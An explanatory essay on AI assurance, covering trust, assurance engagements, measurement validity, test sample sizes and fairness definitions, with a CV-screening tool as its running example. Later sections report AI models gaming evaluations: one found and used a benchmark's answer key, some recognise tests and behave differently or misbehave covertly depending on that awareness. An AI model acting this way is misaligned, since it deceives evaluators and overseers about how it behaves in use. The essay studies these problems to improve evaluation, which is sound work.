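# What AI assurance is for: producing evidence about AI systems and communicating it consistently

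## What AI assurance is and the two problems it addresses

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system, or how an organisation governs it, and communicating the results so that other people can decide how far to rely on the system. The term comes from accountancy, where an independent firm examines a company's financial statements so that investors who never see the books have some reason to trust the statements. Cyber security and quality management later adopted the idea. In 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, began studying how it might apply to AI, as it explained in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). A market has developed since then, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that it includes more than 524 companies in Britain.

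The subject is still unsettled. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told a conference of accountants that AI assurance has no fixed definition, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025). (ICAEW is the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, which hosted the event.)

### An employer, a vendor and a CV-screening tool

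Suppose an employer is buying software that reads CVs and decides which applicants a recruiter will see. The vendor says the tool is accurate and fair, but the employer has no good way to check. It has probably not seen the training data, and its staff might not know what to look for even if the vendor handed everything over. Applicants are in a worse position, since some will not know that software read their CV.

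In April 2021, the CDEI compared a case much like this one with a supermarket ready meal. The shop and the shopper rely on food standards and on checks along the supply chain, as far back as the farm, rather than testing the meal's safety themselves. By contrast, the CDEI found only a fragmented set of assurance services for AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

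In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (December 2021), the CDEI divided the employer's difficulty into an information problem and a communication problem.

The information problem is that somebody has to evaluate, reliably and consistently, whether the tool deserves trust. This is difficult because "accurate" might mean that the tool agrees with the employer's past recruiters, or that the people it selects turn out to be good at the job, and a tool could do well on one and badly on the other. Fairness is even harder to evaluate because researchers have proposed many ways to measure bias, and the CDEI observed that this variety makes it difficult to understand what a given result measures. Two competent assessors could examine the same tool with different measures, and the employer could not compare their findings.

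The communication problem is getting evidence from whoever holds it to the people who need it, at a level of complexity they can use. A data scientist working for the employer may want error rates for each group of applicants and a description of the test CVs. The head of recruitment wants to know whether to buy the system. According to the CDEI, an applicant needs to understand enough to exercise their rights. Each shorter version leaves out conditions, sometimes important ones. For example, "We found no gap between men and women among applicants for graduate jobs" can easily be shortened to "tested for bias".

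The employer gets no help from an excellent evaluation if it is reported only in an unreadable appendix. A clear certificate based on a poor test is arguably worse than no certificate, because people will believe it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Both problems involve the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. The CDEI calls a system trustworthy if it deserves people's trust. People may still not trust such a system, and they can trust things that do not deserve it.

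If the employer trusts a screening tool that is not trustworthy, the CDEI calls this misplaced trust, and good applicants lose out. If the tool is sound but the employer refuses to use it, the result is unjustified mistrust. This harm is less visible because the news doesn't cover the better hires a company failed to make. Justified trust requires that the tool deserve trust and that the employer trust it based on evidence.

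In a fourth combination, which the CDEI does not name, the tool is bad and the employer knows it. That is also a success. The CDEI does write of people directing their "trust or distrust accordingly", and this point deserves more weight than it usually gets, because an employer would learn nothing from a process that could only reassure.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoted in the TEA platform's *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, argues that a society in which people can place trust needs ways to "actively check one another's claims", but concedes that this is quite hard for many of us. That difficulty is a reason to organise the checking, which assurance does by dividing the labour. The employer then faces a different difficulty, which is having to trust the checker.

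Assurance sometimes fails. The CDEI cites Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to show false emissions figures during testing, and the credit rating agencies that gave triple-A ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, long-established arrangements for checking produced misplaced trust on a very large scale. The CDEI regards such failures as exceptions in a well-functioning system, which may be right, but AI does not yet have such a system.

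More checking is not always better. The CDEI describes a balance between the costs of mistrust, misplaced trust and assurance itself. For example, a café hiring a weekend assistant cannot sensibly pay for the examination that a national retailer ought to want.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

The CDEI adopted accountants' definition of an assurance engagement as a model for AI. Under that definition, an engagement must contain five elements.

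| Element | What it requires | For the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | A responsible party, answerable for the thing under assessment; an assessor (accountants say "practitioner"); and an intended user, who will rely on the conclusion | The vendor; an outside auditing firm; the employer, and perhaps applicants or a regulator |
| Subject matter | Something identifiable that an assessor can evaluate or measure consistently | The tool's pass rates for different groups of applicants, or the vendor's procedure for retesting after an update |
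| Suitable criteria | Benchmarks for judging the subject matter | A stated definition of fairness with a threshold, and a stated meaning of "accurate" |
| Sufficient and appropriate evidence | Enough evidence, of a relevant and reliable kind | Results on CVs that resemble those the employer receives, plus records of how the vendor built and tested the tool |
| Conclusion | A statement of the assurance that the assessor obtained | An opinion on whether the tool met the criteria, for a stated use |

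The accountants' framework requires three parties, and ICAEW's *The five elements* explains that at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. If the vendor's engineers checked the tool for their own benefit, that would not qualify. A check on the managers' work for the vendor's board could qualify, because ICAEW counts the board and the managers as different parties within one organisation.

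The intended users also affect how an assurance report is written. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules for accountants worldwide. Its general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), defines intended users as the people the practitioner expects to use the report. An assessor who expects only the employer to read the report has no particular reason to make it understandable to applicants.

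The criteria cause most of the difficulty, though. According to ICAEW, suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool is fair" does not meet this standard until someone states what would count as unfair. A precise criterion can still be the wrong one. As the CDEI points out, performance testing can show whether a system meets its specified requirements but not whether those requirements suit the use. For example, if "accurate" means "agrees with past recruiters", the tool can score highly by reproducing their prejudices.

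The CDEI says that where people disagree about an assessment, the vendor or assessor should not set the criteria alone, and the user must at least agree to them. It thinks a universal standard of fairness is very unlikely, but hopes for common ways to measure bias, with the acceptable amount depending on context. This is sensible but incomplete, because it gives the employer, as the user, a say but leaves the position of applicants rather vague, although they bear most of the consequences if the criteria are poor.

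The fifth element in the CDEI's list is a "conclusion", while the accountants' own list, from ICAEW, has "a written assurance report". This small difference matters for the communication problem, because a conclusion helps only people who receive a document containing it. Accountants also grade conclusions by how much confidence they carry.

### Who does the checking

People in the field often classify assurance by the assessor's relationship to what they assess. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, gives the standard definitions.

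In first-party assessment, the vendor examines its own tool. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the tool, such as the employer running trials before it signs the contract. ISO/IEC also includes consumer groups and regulators that protect the public in this category. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the tool.

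Under ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which an assessment is third-party if the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include assessors from another department of the same company. An employer who sees "third-party assessed" in a sales brochure should therefore ask which definition the vendor is using.

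The CDEI thought first- and second-party assurance would often be insufficient, because the businesses involved have their own interests. Third-party assurance may not be much better when the vendor pays for it.

### Measure, evaluate, communicate

The CDEI's 2023 collection of techniques defined assurance as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" whether a system meets relevant criteria, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) explains each step. Measuring means gathering qualitative and quantitative data on how a system functions. Evaluating means assessing its risks and impacts, for example against benchmarks in standards or regulatory guidance. Communicating means sharing the findings inside and outside the organisation, through reports, dashboards or eventually certificates.

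Measuring and evaluating address the information problem, and communicating addresses the other. It is useful to separate measuring from evaluating because a measurement still has to be interpreted. The UK government gives the example of an imaginary company that has built its own system to sift job candidates. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the system is more likely to pass candidates who live in a certain area. This measurement becomes a possible finding of bias only when the auditor reasons that home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

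The auditor then presents recommendations to the developers and helps them fix the system. The communication problem hardly arises in this example, because the people who need the finding are already involved in the audit. An employer who buys a tool, however, took no part in the audit and has to get the finding from the vendor, who might prefer to keep it quiet.

The guidance is weaker on this last step. In one passage the UK government describes assurance as helping organisations "communicate that their systems are trustworthy", which assumes a favourable result. The 2021 wording was better because it mentioned distrust.

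### Testing, evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

These words overlap in practice, but they have reasonably distinct core meanings, most of which ISO/IEC has fixed.

Testing means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of something, such as running a batch of CVs through the tool and recording who passes. In the UK guidance, evaluation means judging what such results imply, although AI developers often use "evaluation" for the test itself. Auditing means gathering relevant information and assessing it objectively to establish how far the tool, or the vendor's process, meets requirements set beforehand.

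Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets specified requirements. When the vendor makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is a formal statement by an accreditation body that a certifier, tester or inspector is competent. In the UK, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which would examine the screening tool's certifier rather than the tool itself.

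The term "audit" causes the most confusion. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the CDEI complained that people use it for both compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, and risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works. For example, a risk assurance audit for bias might give a hiring tool two CVs with equal qualifications, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the results. This can be informative even without a standard. But the CDEI considered AI "auditing" without commonly accepted standards to be closer to advice, because it depends so heavily on the auditor's judgement. Accountants make the same distinction under ISAE 3000, which does not count consulting as an assurance engagement.

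Accountants and some AI researchers also disagree about how audit and assurance relate. Accountants treat an audit as one kind of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) uses "audit" for an engagement on historical financial information that gives the higher of two levels of assurance. Kim and colleagues instead use "audit" for a punitive review of outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for work that covers both outcomes and the processes behind them, continues throughout a system's life, and aims at improvement.

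They attribute this contrast to business accounting, but accounting standards do not support it, and ISO/IEC lists processes and management systems among the things one can audit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an audit is a major element of assurance, and that other researchers use "audit" for examinations spanning a system's whole life. The accountants' usage is safer, but the concern behind the contrast is worth keeping. If the vendor updates the screening tool every month, examining its outputs in January may reveal little about the version that reads CVs in June, so the employer would also want to know how the vendor manages changes.

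Specialists who accept that both problems exist disagree about how to solve them. Some prioritize better measurement, others an independent auditor's conclusion, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, or standard disclosures and certificates. Four questions apply to all of these approaches: whether readers understand the reports they receive, whether anyone can rely on assessors whom developers choose and pay, whether common rules make reports consistent, and whether the same people should gather the evidence and report on it.

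## The view that assurance depends first on measurement

Some specialists want most of the effort in AI assurance to go into test methods. They reason that an assurance report cannot be better than the measurements it relies on. If the vendor of a CV-screening tool measured the wrong thing or tested too few CVs, neither an auditor's signature nor a well-designed certificate will make the result reliable.

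Many of these ideas come from metrology, the science of measurement, and from social sciences such as psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. In January 2026, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced a Centre for AI Measurement and wrote of the "critical need for scientifically robust approaches for AI assurance".

Kaur (2026) gives a mathematical version of this view in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The paper defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the most that a single result could shift the odds that a system is too risky, given a fixed testing budget. The ceiling depends on the test procedure and the budget. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that rescoring, combining or reformatting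 the results afterwards can lose information but cannot add any, so the way results are reported cannot raise the ceiling.

That is a strong argument for measuring well, but a weaker one for spending most of the money on measurement, because a field could already measure well and report its results badly. People who put measurement first therefore also have to show that current tests are poor, and much of their recent work tries to do so.

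### From impact assessment to formal verification

Much of assurance involves no measurement in the strict sense. The CDEI placed assurance techniques on a spectrum. At one end is impact assessment, for harms that are uncertain, ambiguous or still in the future. At the other is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check properties that can be stated exactly. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later published a similar list, and its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* also shows the stages of a system's life at which each technique applies.

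| Technique | What it can establish | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | That an organisation considered likely effects on equality, privacy and so on, and planned for them | Almost everywhere, because nobody can observe harms that have not happened |
| Impact evaluation | What happened to people once the system was in use | Deciding which effects the system caused |
| Risk assessment | Which failures could disrupt the business that runs the assessment | Estimating how likely and how bad each failure is |
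| Bias audit | Whether data or outcomes differ between groups | Choosing the groups and the measure, and deciding which differences are unfair |
| Compliance audit | Whether an organisation follows its own policies, a standard or the law | Interpreting the rules, and deciding whether they are any good |
| Conformity assessment | Whether a product meets stated requirements before it reaches the market | Choosing the tests and inspections that go into it |
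| Certification | That an independent body found that something meets a standard | Writing the standard |
| Performance testing | How well a system does on stated tasks | Choosing the tasks, scoring the answers and setting the pass mark |
| Formal verification | That a system has a mathematically stated property in every case the proof covers | Choosing the property |

Compliance audits mostly produce evidence about governance, and performance tests produce evidence about the system. An employer needs both kinds, since a vendor with a good retesting procedure may still sell a bad tool.

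An assessment can produce a score without anyone measuring the system. The CDEI describes the Canadian government's compulsory impact assessment for automated decision systems, a questionnaire that produces a score from 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. The score summarises officials' answers, which they can give without running the system. ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria for AI, wants every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer. That makes auditors more likely to agree, but a criterion such as "the vendor has a written retesting procedure" can be met even if the procedure fails to catch any problems.

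Even formal verification requires some judgement. The CDEI states that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair. A mathematician might prove that a screening tool never reads the date-of-birth field, but the tool could still estimate someone's age from the year they left school.

At the scoping stage, before there is a system to run, DSIT lists impact assessment and compliance audit but no performance testing. Impact evaluation has to wait until the system is in live operation. Better test methods can therefore do little to inform the earliest decisions, including whether to build the system.

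### How a test result becomes evidence

Suppose the vendor says its screening tool is 90% accurate. Getting from that number to a good reason to buy the tool takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can make the number useless.

The tester begins by defining the claim. A claim that a tool is "accurate" needs a reference, a population and a threshold, as in "On graduate applications to this employer, the tool agrees with a panel of three recruiters at least 85% of the time." Researchers often do this step badly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the concept they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy.

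The best inputs are usually a random sample of the applications that the tool will receive. Vendors may find it easier to use CVs they already have, or ones they wrote themselves, which tend to be tidier.

The tester should then run each CV more than once, because language models generate text partly at random and may give the same applicant different answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that repeating the runs reduces the error from this randomness, but not the error from having picked these test questions rather than others. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, answering each one twice cuts the variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises testers not to turn down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness,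 just to get steadier results, since that changes the system under test.

Scoring is easy if the tool only outputs "pass" or "reject". If it writes a summary of each applicant, a person or, often now, another AI model has to grade the summaries. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of such AI graders, separates random errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, from systematic errors, which push results in the same direction. A grader biased toward long answers would make systematic errors, and grading everything five times would not reveal them.

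AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so even a correct final answer can be misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading the record of what the agent did. In *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues recount an example that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was in, found the answer key and used it. Anyone who scored only the answers would have credited the model with good research.

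The tester then estimates the uncertainty and finally argues from the test results to real use. Kaur gives three conditions for this last step. The test needs enough trials, its inputs need to represent real use, and success on the test items needs to extend to other cases, rather than show only that the system has learned to pass the test. A formula can settle whether there were enough trials, but the other two conditions need an argument, which people can reasonably dispute.

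### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, took two ideas from the social sciences and applied them to software that scores people.

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, including on different days when nothing relevant has changed. For example, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers hardly ever improve that much in a year, so something was wrong with the measure.

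A measure is valid if it captures what its makers intend it to capture. A measure can be very reliable without being valid. For example, men and women both overstate their height on dating sites. A researcher who collected a million profiles would get a very steady average for each sex, but both averages would be too high, and the men's would be off by more.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. A hiring tool, for example, might rate applicants by how closely they resemble people whom past recruiters shortlisted. Its ratings have face validity if they look plausible to someone who knows the work. Content validity is harder to achieve, because the ratings must cover what makes a person suitable and nothing else, and old shortlists also reflect the recruiters' habits. The ratings have convergent validity if they agree with established measures of suitability, such as a well-tested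 work sample, and discriminant validity if they do not track something different, such as the applicant's postcode.

If highly rated people go on to do well in the job, the tool has predictive validity. It has hypothesis validity, which is closely related, if the ratings support what researchers have good reason to believe about suitability, for example that relevant training raises it. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the ratings. If good applicants learn to write their CVs for the software, that counts against the tool as a measure.

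All of these are matters of degree, so a vendor who calls a test "validated" has not said very much.

Their best example is from American healthcare. Some hospitals used software to find patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its designers assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model, they found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. The software could have passed a performance test by predicting actual costs perfectly and still have picked the wrong patients.

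Tests of AI models have the same problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should be less similar to the ranking from, say, a reasoning benchmark.

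But safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, and benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. The most serious problem for assurance was BBQ-accuracy, a bias benchmark that ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Desai and colleagues add that it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model. A buyer who sees a good score may therefore be looking at evidence that the model reasons well, rather than that it is unbiased.

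Safety benchmarks agree only weakly with one another. This could mean that some of them are invalid, or that their designers had different but equally legitimate ideas of, for example, bias. In either case, a buyer comparing two products may find that two scores under the same heading are not comparable.

### What 400 test cases can establish

Now suppose the test is valid and the tool gives the right answer on 360 of 400 independent CVs, or 90%. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 3 points, so the tool's true accuracy on CVs like these is probably between 87% and 93%. An employer who wanted 85% accuracy can be fairly confident that the tool meets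 that standard, but one who wanted 90% can't tell yet. Halving the margin would take four times as many CVs.

Claims about fairness need more data, because they concern subgroups within the sample. If 25 of the 400 CVs came from people over 55, the margin of error for that group at 90% accuracy would be about 12 points. The tool could treat older applicants considerably worse without the test revealing it.

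Comparisons between products are also less certain than they look. If a rival tool scores 87% on its own 400 CVs, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about 4.4 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. Miller recommends giving both tools the same cases and comparing the results case by case. If the tools tend to get the same CVs wrong (a correlation of 0.5, say), the margin falls to about 3.1 points without extra testing, though in this example that is still slightly larger than the difference between the tools.

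The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose a tester submits 300 applications and the tool never makes some serious mistake, such as showing one applicant's details to another. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, this result rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, zero failures in n independent trials puts the upper limit at about 3/n. For a retailer with 50,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 failures.

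To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 clean trials. One in a million needs three million.

Kaur applied the same reasoning to safety benchmarks, calculating how much a clean result should shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate nearly 14-fold if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3-fold if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate falls below about one in 72,000. By this reasoning, benchmarks are adequate for common harms but hopeless for very rare ones, and a developer can work out which case applies before running the test.

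Better tests may help more than bigger ones. Kaur imagines a red team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match this if the harm rate were one in a thousand. But if the red team also broke safe models 90% of the time, its failure would provide no evidence of safety, so a red team's success rate alone is a poor guide to its value. These percentages are invented, and a tester could estimate real ones only by trying the red team on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

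The calculations so far assume independent cases, but testers often write several questions about one passage or ten versions of one CV. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times larger, so the questions provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In the worst case, 400 test CVs made from 40 originals provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 9. If 300 trials without a failure were made by rewording 30 prompts, they might rule out only failure rates above 10%.

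Unrepresentative test cases are a worse problem, because the margin of error does not reflect the error they cause. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of applicants with conventional careers and 60% of those with long career breaks. If 5% of the test CVs contain career breaks, the tool will score about 93%. If 30% of the employer's applicants have them, its accuracy in use will be under 85%. Testing ten times as many CVs with the same mix would narrow the margin of error, but the score would still be about 93%.

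### One model, set up in eight ways

A single accuracy figure can also be correct but omit most of what a user needs to know. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) shows this with a task that a public body might give to an AI model.

Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions that MPs had put to the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so Yorke could compare the model's labels with theirs. Yorke ran the model in eight configurations, all of them reasonable choices. They differed, for example, in whether the instructions included worked examples, whether they mentioned the historical period, and whether the model reasoned before it answered.

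Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different configurations. For 17.9% of the questions, the model matched the human coders under some configurations but not others. If a screening tool behaved like this, the vendor's choice of prompt would determine the outcome of some people's applications, and nobody could tell from the accuracy figures.

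Some of this was plain unreliability. Yorke ran the default configuration five times at temperature zero, which many people expect to give identical answers. Pairs of runs still disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. The alternative configurations disagreed with the default more often, on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

Agreement between configurations did not guarantee that a label was correct either. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders had given a different one. All eight used the same underlying model, so their labels were hardly independent. The coders may have been wrong in some of these cases, and some questions have no single right answer. For example, when an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis, the coders chose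 "Law and Crime". Five configurations did too, and three chose "Social Welfare".

When Yorke dropped every question on which the configurations disagreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. This removed about a quarter of the questions, including half of those about public lands, and a classifier in real use has to deal with unclear cases too. The result should worry anyone who reads assurance reports, because someone could honestly describe the change as restricting the test to clear cases.

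Yorke also tested a rule for human oversight, under which a person would review any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. Under the default it flagged 36.0%, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, so the rule did some good. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged almost no answers, and accuracy among the rest hardly differed from accuracy overall. However, the procedure read the score at one point in the output, which can come before the final answer when the model reasons first, so the score may not reflect confidence in that answer. "A human reviews uncertain cases" would still have been a true description of all eight configurations.

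The overall results varied less. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, although the top two changed places under three of them. That is probably stable enough for someone who wants a rough idea of what Parliament discussed, but it is not stable enough for someone who allocates money according to the ranking.

Yorke then examined 37 UK and EU policy documents to see whether they would reveal such problems. Both sets call for testing and human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, but largely lets providers choose them. A UK framework for public-sector testing gives an example of a pass mark, in which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A guide from six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires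 consistent performance, but none of the passages Yorke cites on consistency prescribes a common measure of agreement between runs.

The documents also do not consistently call for reports of shared errors, cases the tester excluded, or how the review rule picks its cases. The UK documents put more weight on public bodies checking their own use of AI, while the EU documents give providers much of the testing. Yorke proposes a short assurance record covering the intended use, the exact model version and configuration, any exclusions, changes in individual answers, the review rule and anything left untested. This record would overlap with reporting standards for evaluations.

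The study covers only one task and one model, which is now old, and newer models may be steadier. The raw outputs for the original 17 configurations were lost when a cloud account was deleted, and usable labels survived for only eight. The unchanged repeats took place about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have altered the model in between, so the comparison between configurations and repeats is rough. An AI assistant helped code the policy documents, and although Yorke checked every entry, no second person coded them independently. The documents set out requirements and are not evidence of what organisations do.

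The percentages probably do not apply to other systems, but the main lesson does not depend on them. Two configurations can have the same accuracy and be wrong about different people, and a tester can detect this only by comparing individual answers.

### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately violated that assumption with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it recognised an emissions test. The assumption can also fail unintentionally with advanced language models, which often show signs of recognising a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it seemed to be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

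Given this figure, anyone applying the test results to deployment needs evidence that the model's suspicion made no difference to its behaviour. The figure does not show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious. Monitoring the model in use is not an easy alternative, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

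Vishwarupe and colleagues formalise this with the "evaluation differential", which is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of test cases, and the developer promises a rate below 10% in use. If other evidence indicates that test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, which exceeds the promised limit even though the test result was within it.

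Extra runs do not help, because they only estimate the same average more precisely. Vishwarupe and colleagues show this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, and the other behaves well half the time in both. Each scores 50% when averaged over an equal mix of the two conditions. A tester has to compare results between the conditions directly to tell the models apart.

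If a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, some claims about it are weakened more than others. "The model can write working attack code" still holds, because a model that did it in a test can do it. "The model deceives people in 5% of cases" becomes much less certain. The claim that buyers and regulators usually want, that bad behaviour stays below some limit, is weakened most, because the model may have behaved well only because the situation looked like a test.

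Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Models also seem to distinguish tests from real use fairly well. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

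Developers do not always report how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for test awareness in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objected that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection seems fair, because readers cannot correct the audit's results for test awareness without knowing which way it shifted them.

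The 43% can't be compared with the 9% for Opus 4.7, because the first counts internal signs that shaped a model's choices and the second counts what a model said. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, in open models, what is called test awareness is at least three loosely related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between different ways of measuring it was statistically significant. Anyone who bases a safety claim on test awareness should therefore say which trait they measured.

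The measurement camp responds by building tests that resemble ordinary use more closely. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment tests than in real use. In simulated deployments, all three rates of awareness were within 2.6 times those in real use. Similar awareness does not guarantee similar behaviour, however. A faithful simulation will also contain rare dangerous situations about as rarely as ordinary use does, so testers would again need millions of trials. They may have to choose between realistic tests that seldom probe the worst behaviour and artificial ones that the model is likely to recognise as tests.

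Models can also behave differently under test even when they don't detect that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AI Security Institute research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A tester who wrote only questions would have got the wrong answer about how sycophantic a model was.

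### Who decides what is good enough

The main objection to putting measurement first is that people cannot tell from a measurement alone what is acceptable, or to whom. A 10% error rate may be fine for sorting old parliamentary questions but intolerable for rejecting job applicants. The employer might accept that rate, while the rejected applicants would not.

Fairness is hard to measure because definitions of it can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are suitable for a job, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool passes 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it passes 40 suitable applicants and 10 unsuitable ones, so a pass is right 80% of the time. In the second it passes 16 suitable applicants and 16 unsuitable ones, so a pass is right half the time. The tool is fair under a definition that requires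 equal error rates, but unfair under one that requires a pass to be right equally often in both groups. When the proportion of suitable applicants differs between groups, no realistic tool can satisfy both definitions.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The vendor replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. More data could not have resolved the disagreement, because the two sides defined fairness differently.

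Researchers in the measurement camp mostly accept this. Yorke writes that tests cannot by themselves determine how much variation is acceptable for a particular use, or who should take responsibility for that judgement. Jacobs and Wallach go further and argue that many technical disputes about fairness are really disputes about values, which mathematics has made harder for the people affected to follow. In their view, careful measurement helps to separate the technical questions from the questions about values. Once someone states which idea of fairness a test is meant to capture, others can check whether it does and argue openly about whether that idea was the right one. Jacobs and Wallach also count a measure's consequences as part of its validity, so a measure that does harm in use cannot be excused as merely technical.

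This is a good reply. A simpler one is that whoever decides what is acceptable has to know what they are accepting. Before Yorke's experiment, a public body might well have accepted "70% accurate" without realising how many of the labels depended on the prompt. But the reply also weakens the idea that measurement comes first, because the tester starts by defining the claim, and for a contested idea such as fairness, somebody has to make a choice about values before measuring anything.

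## The view that an independent auditor's conclusion is what users need

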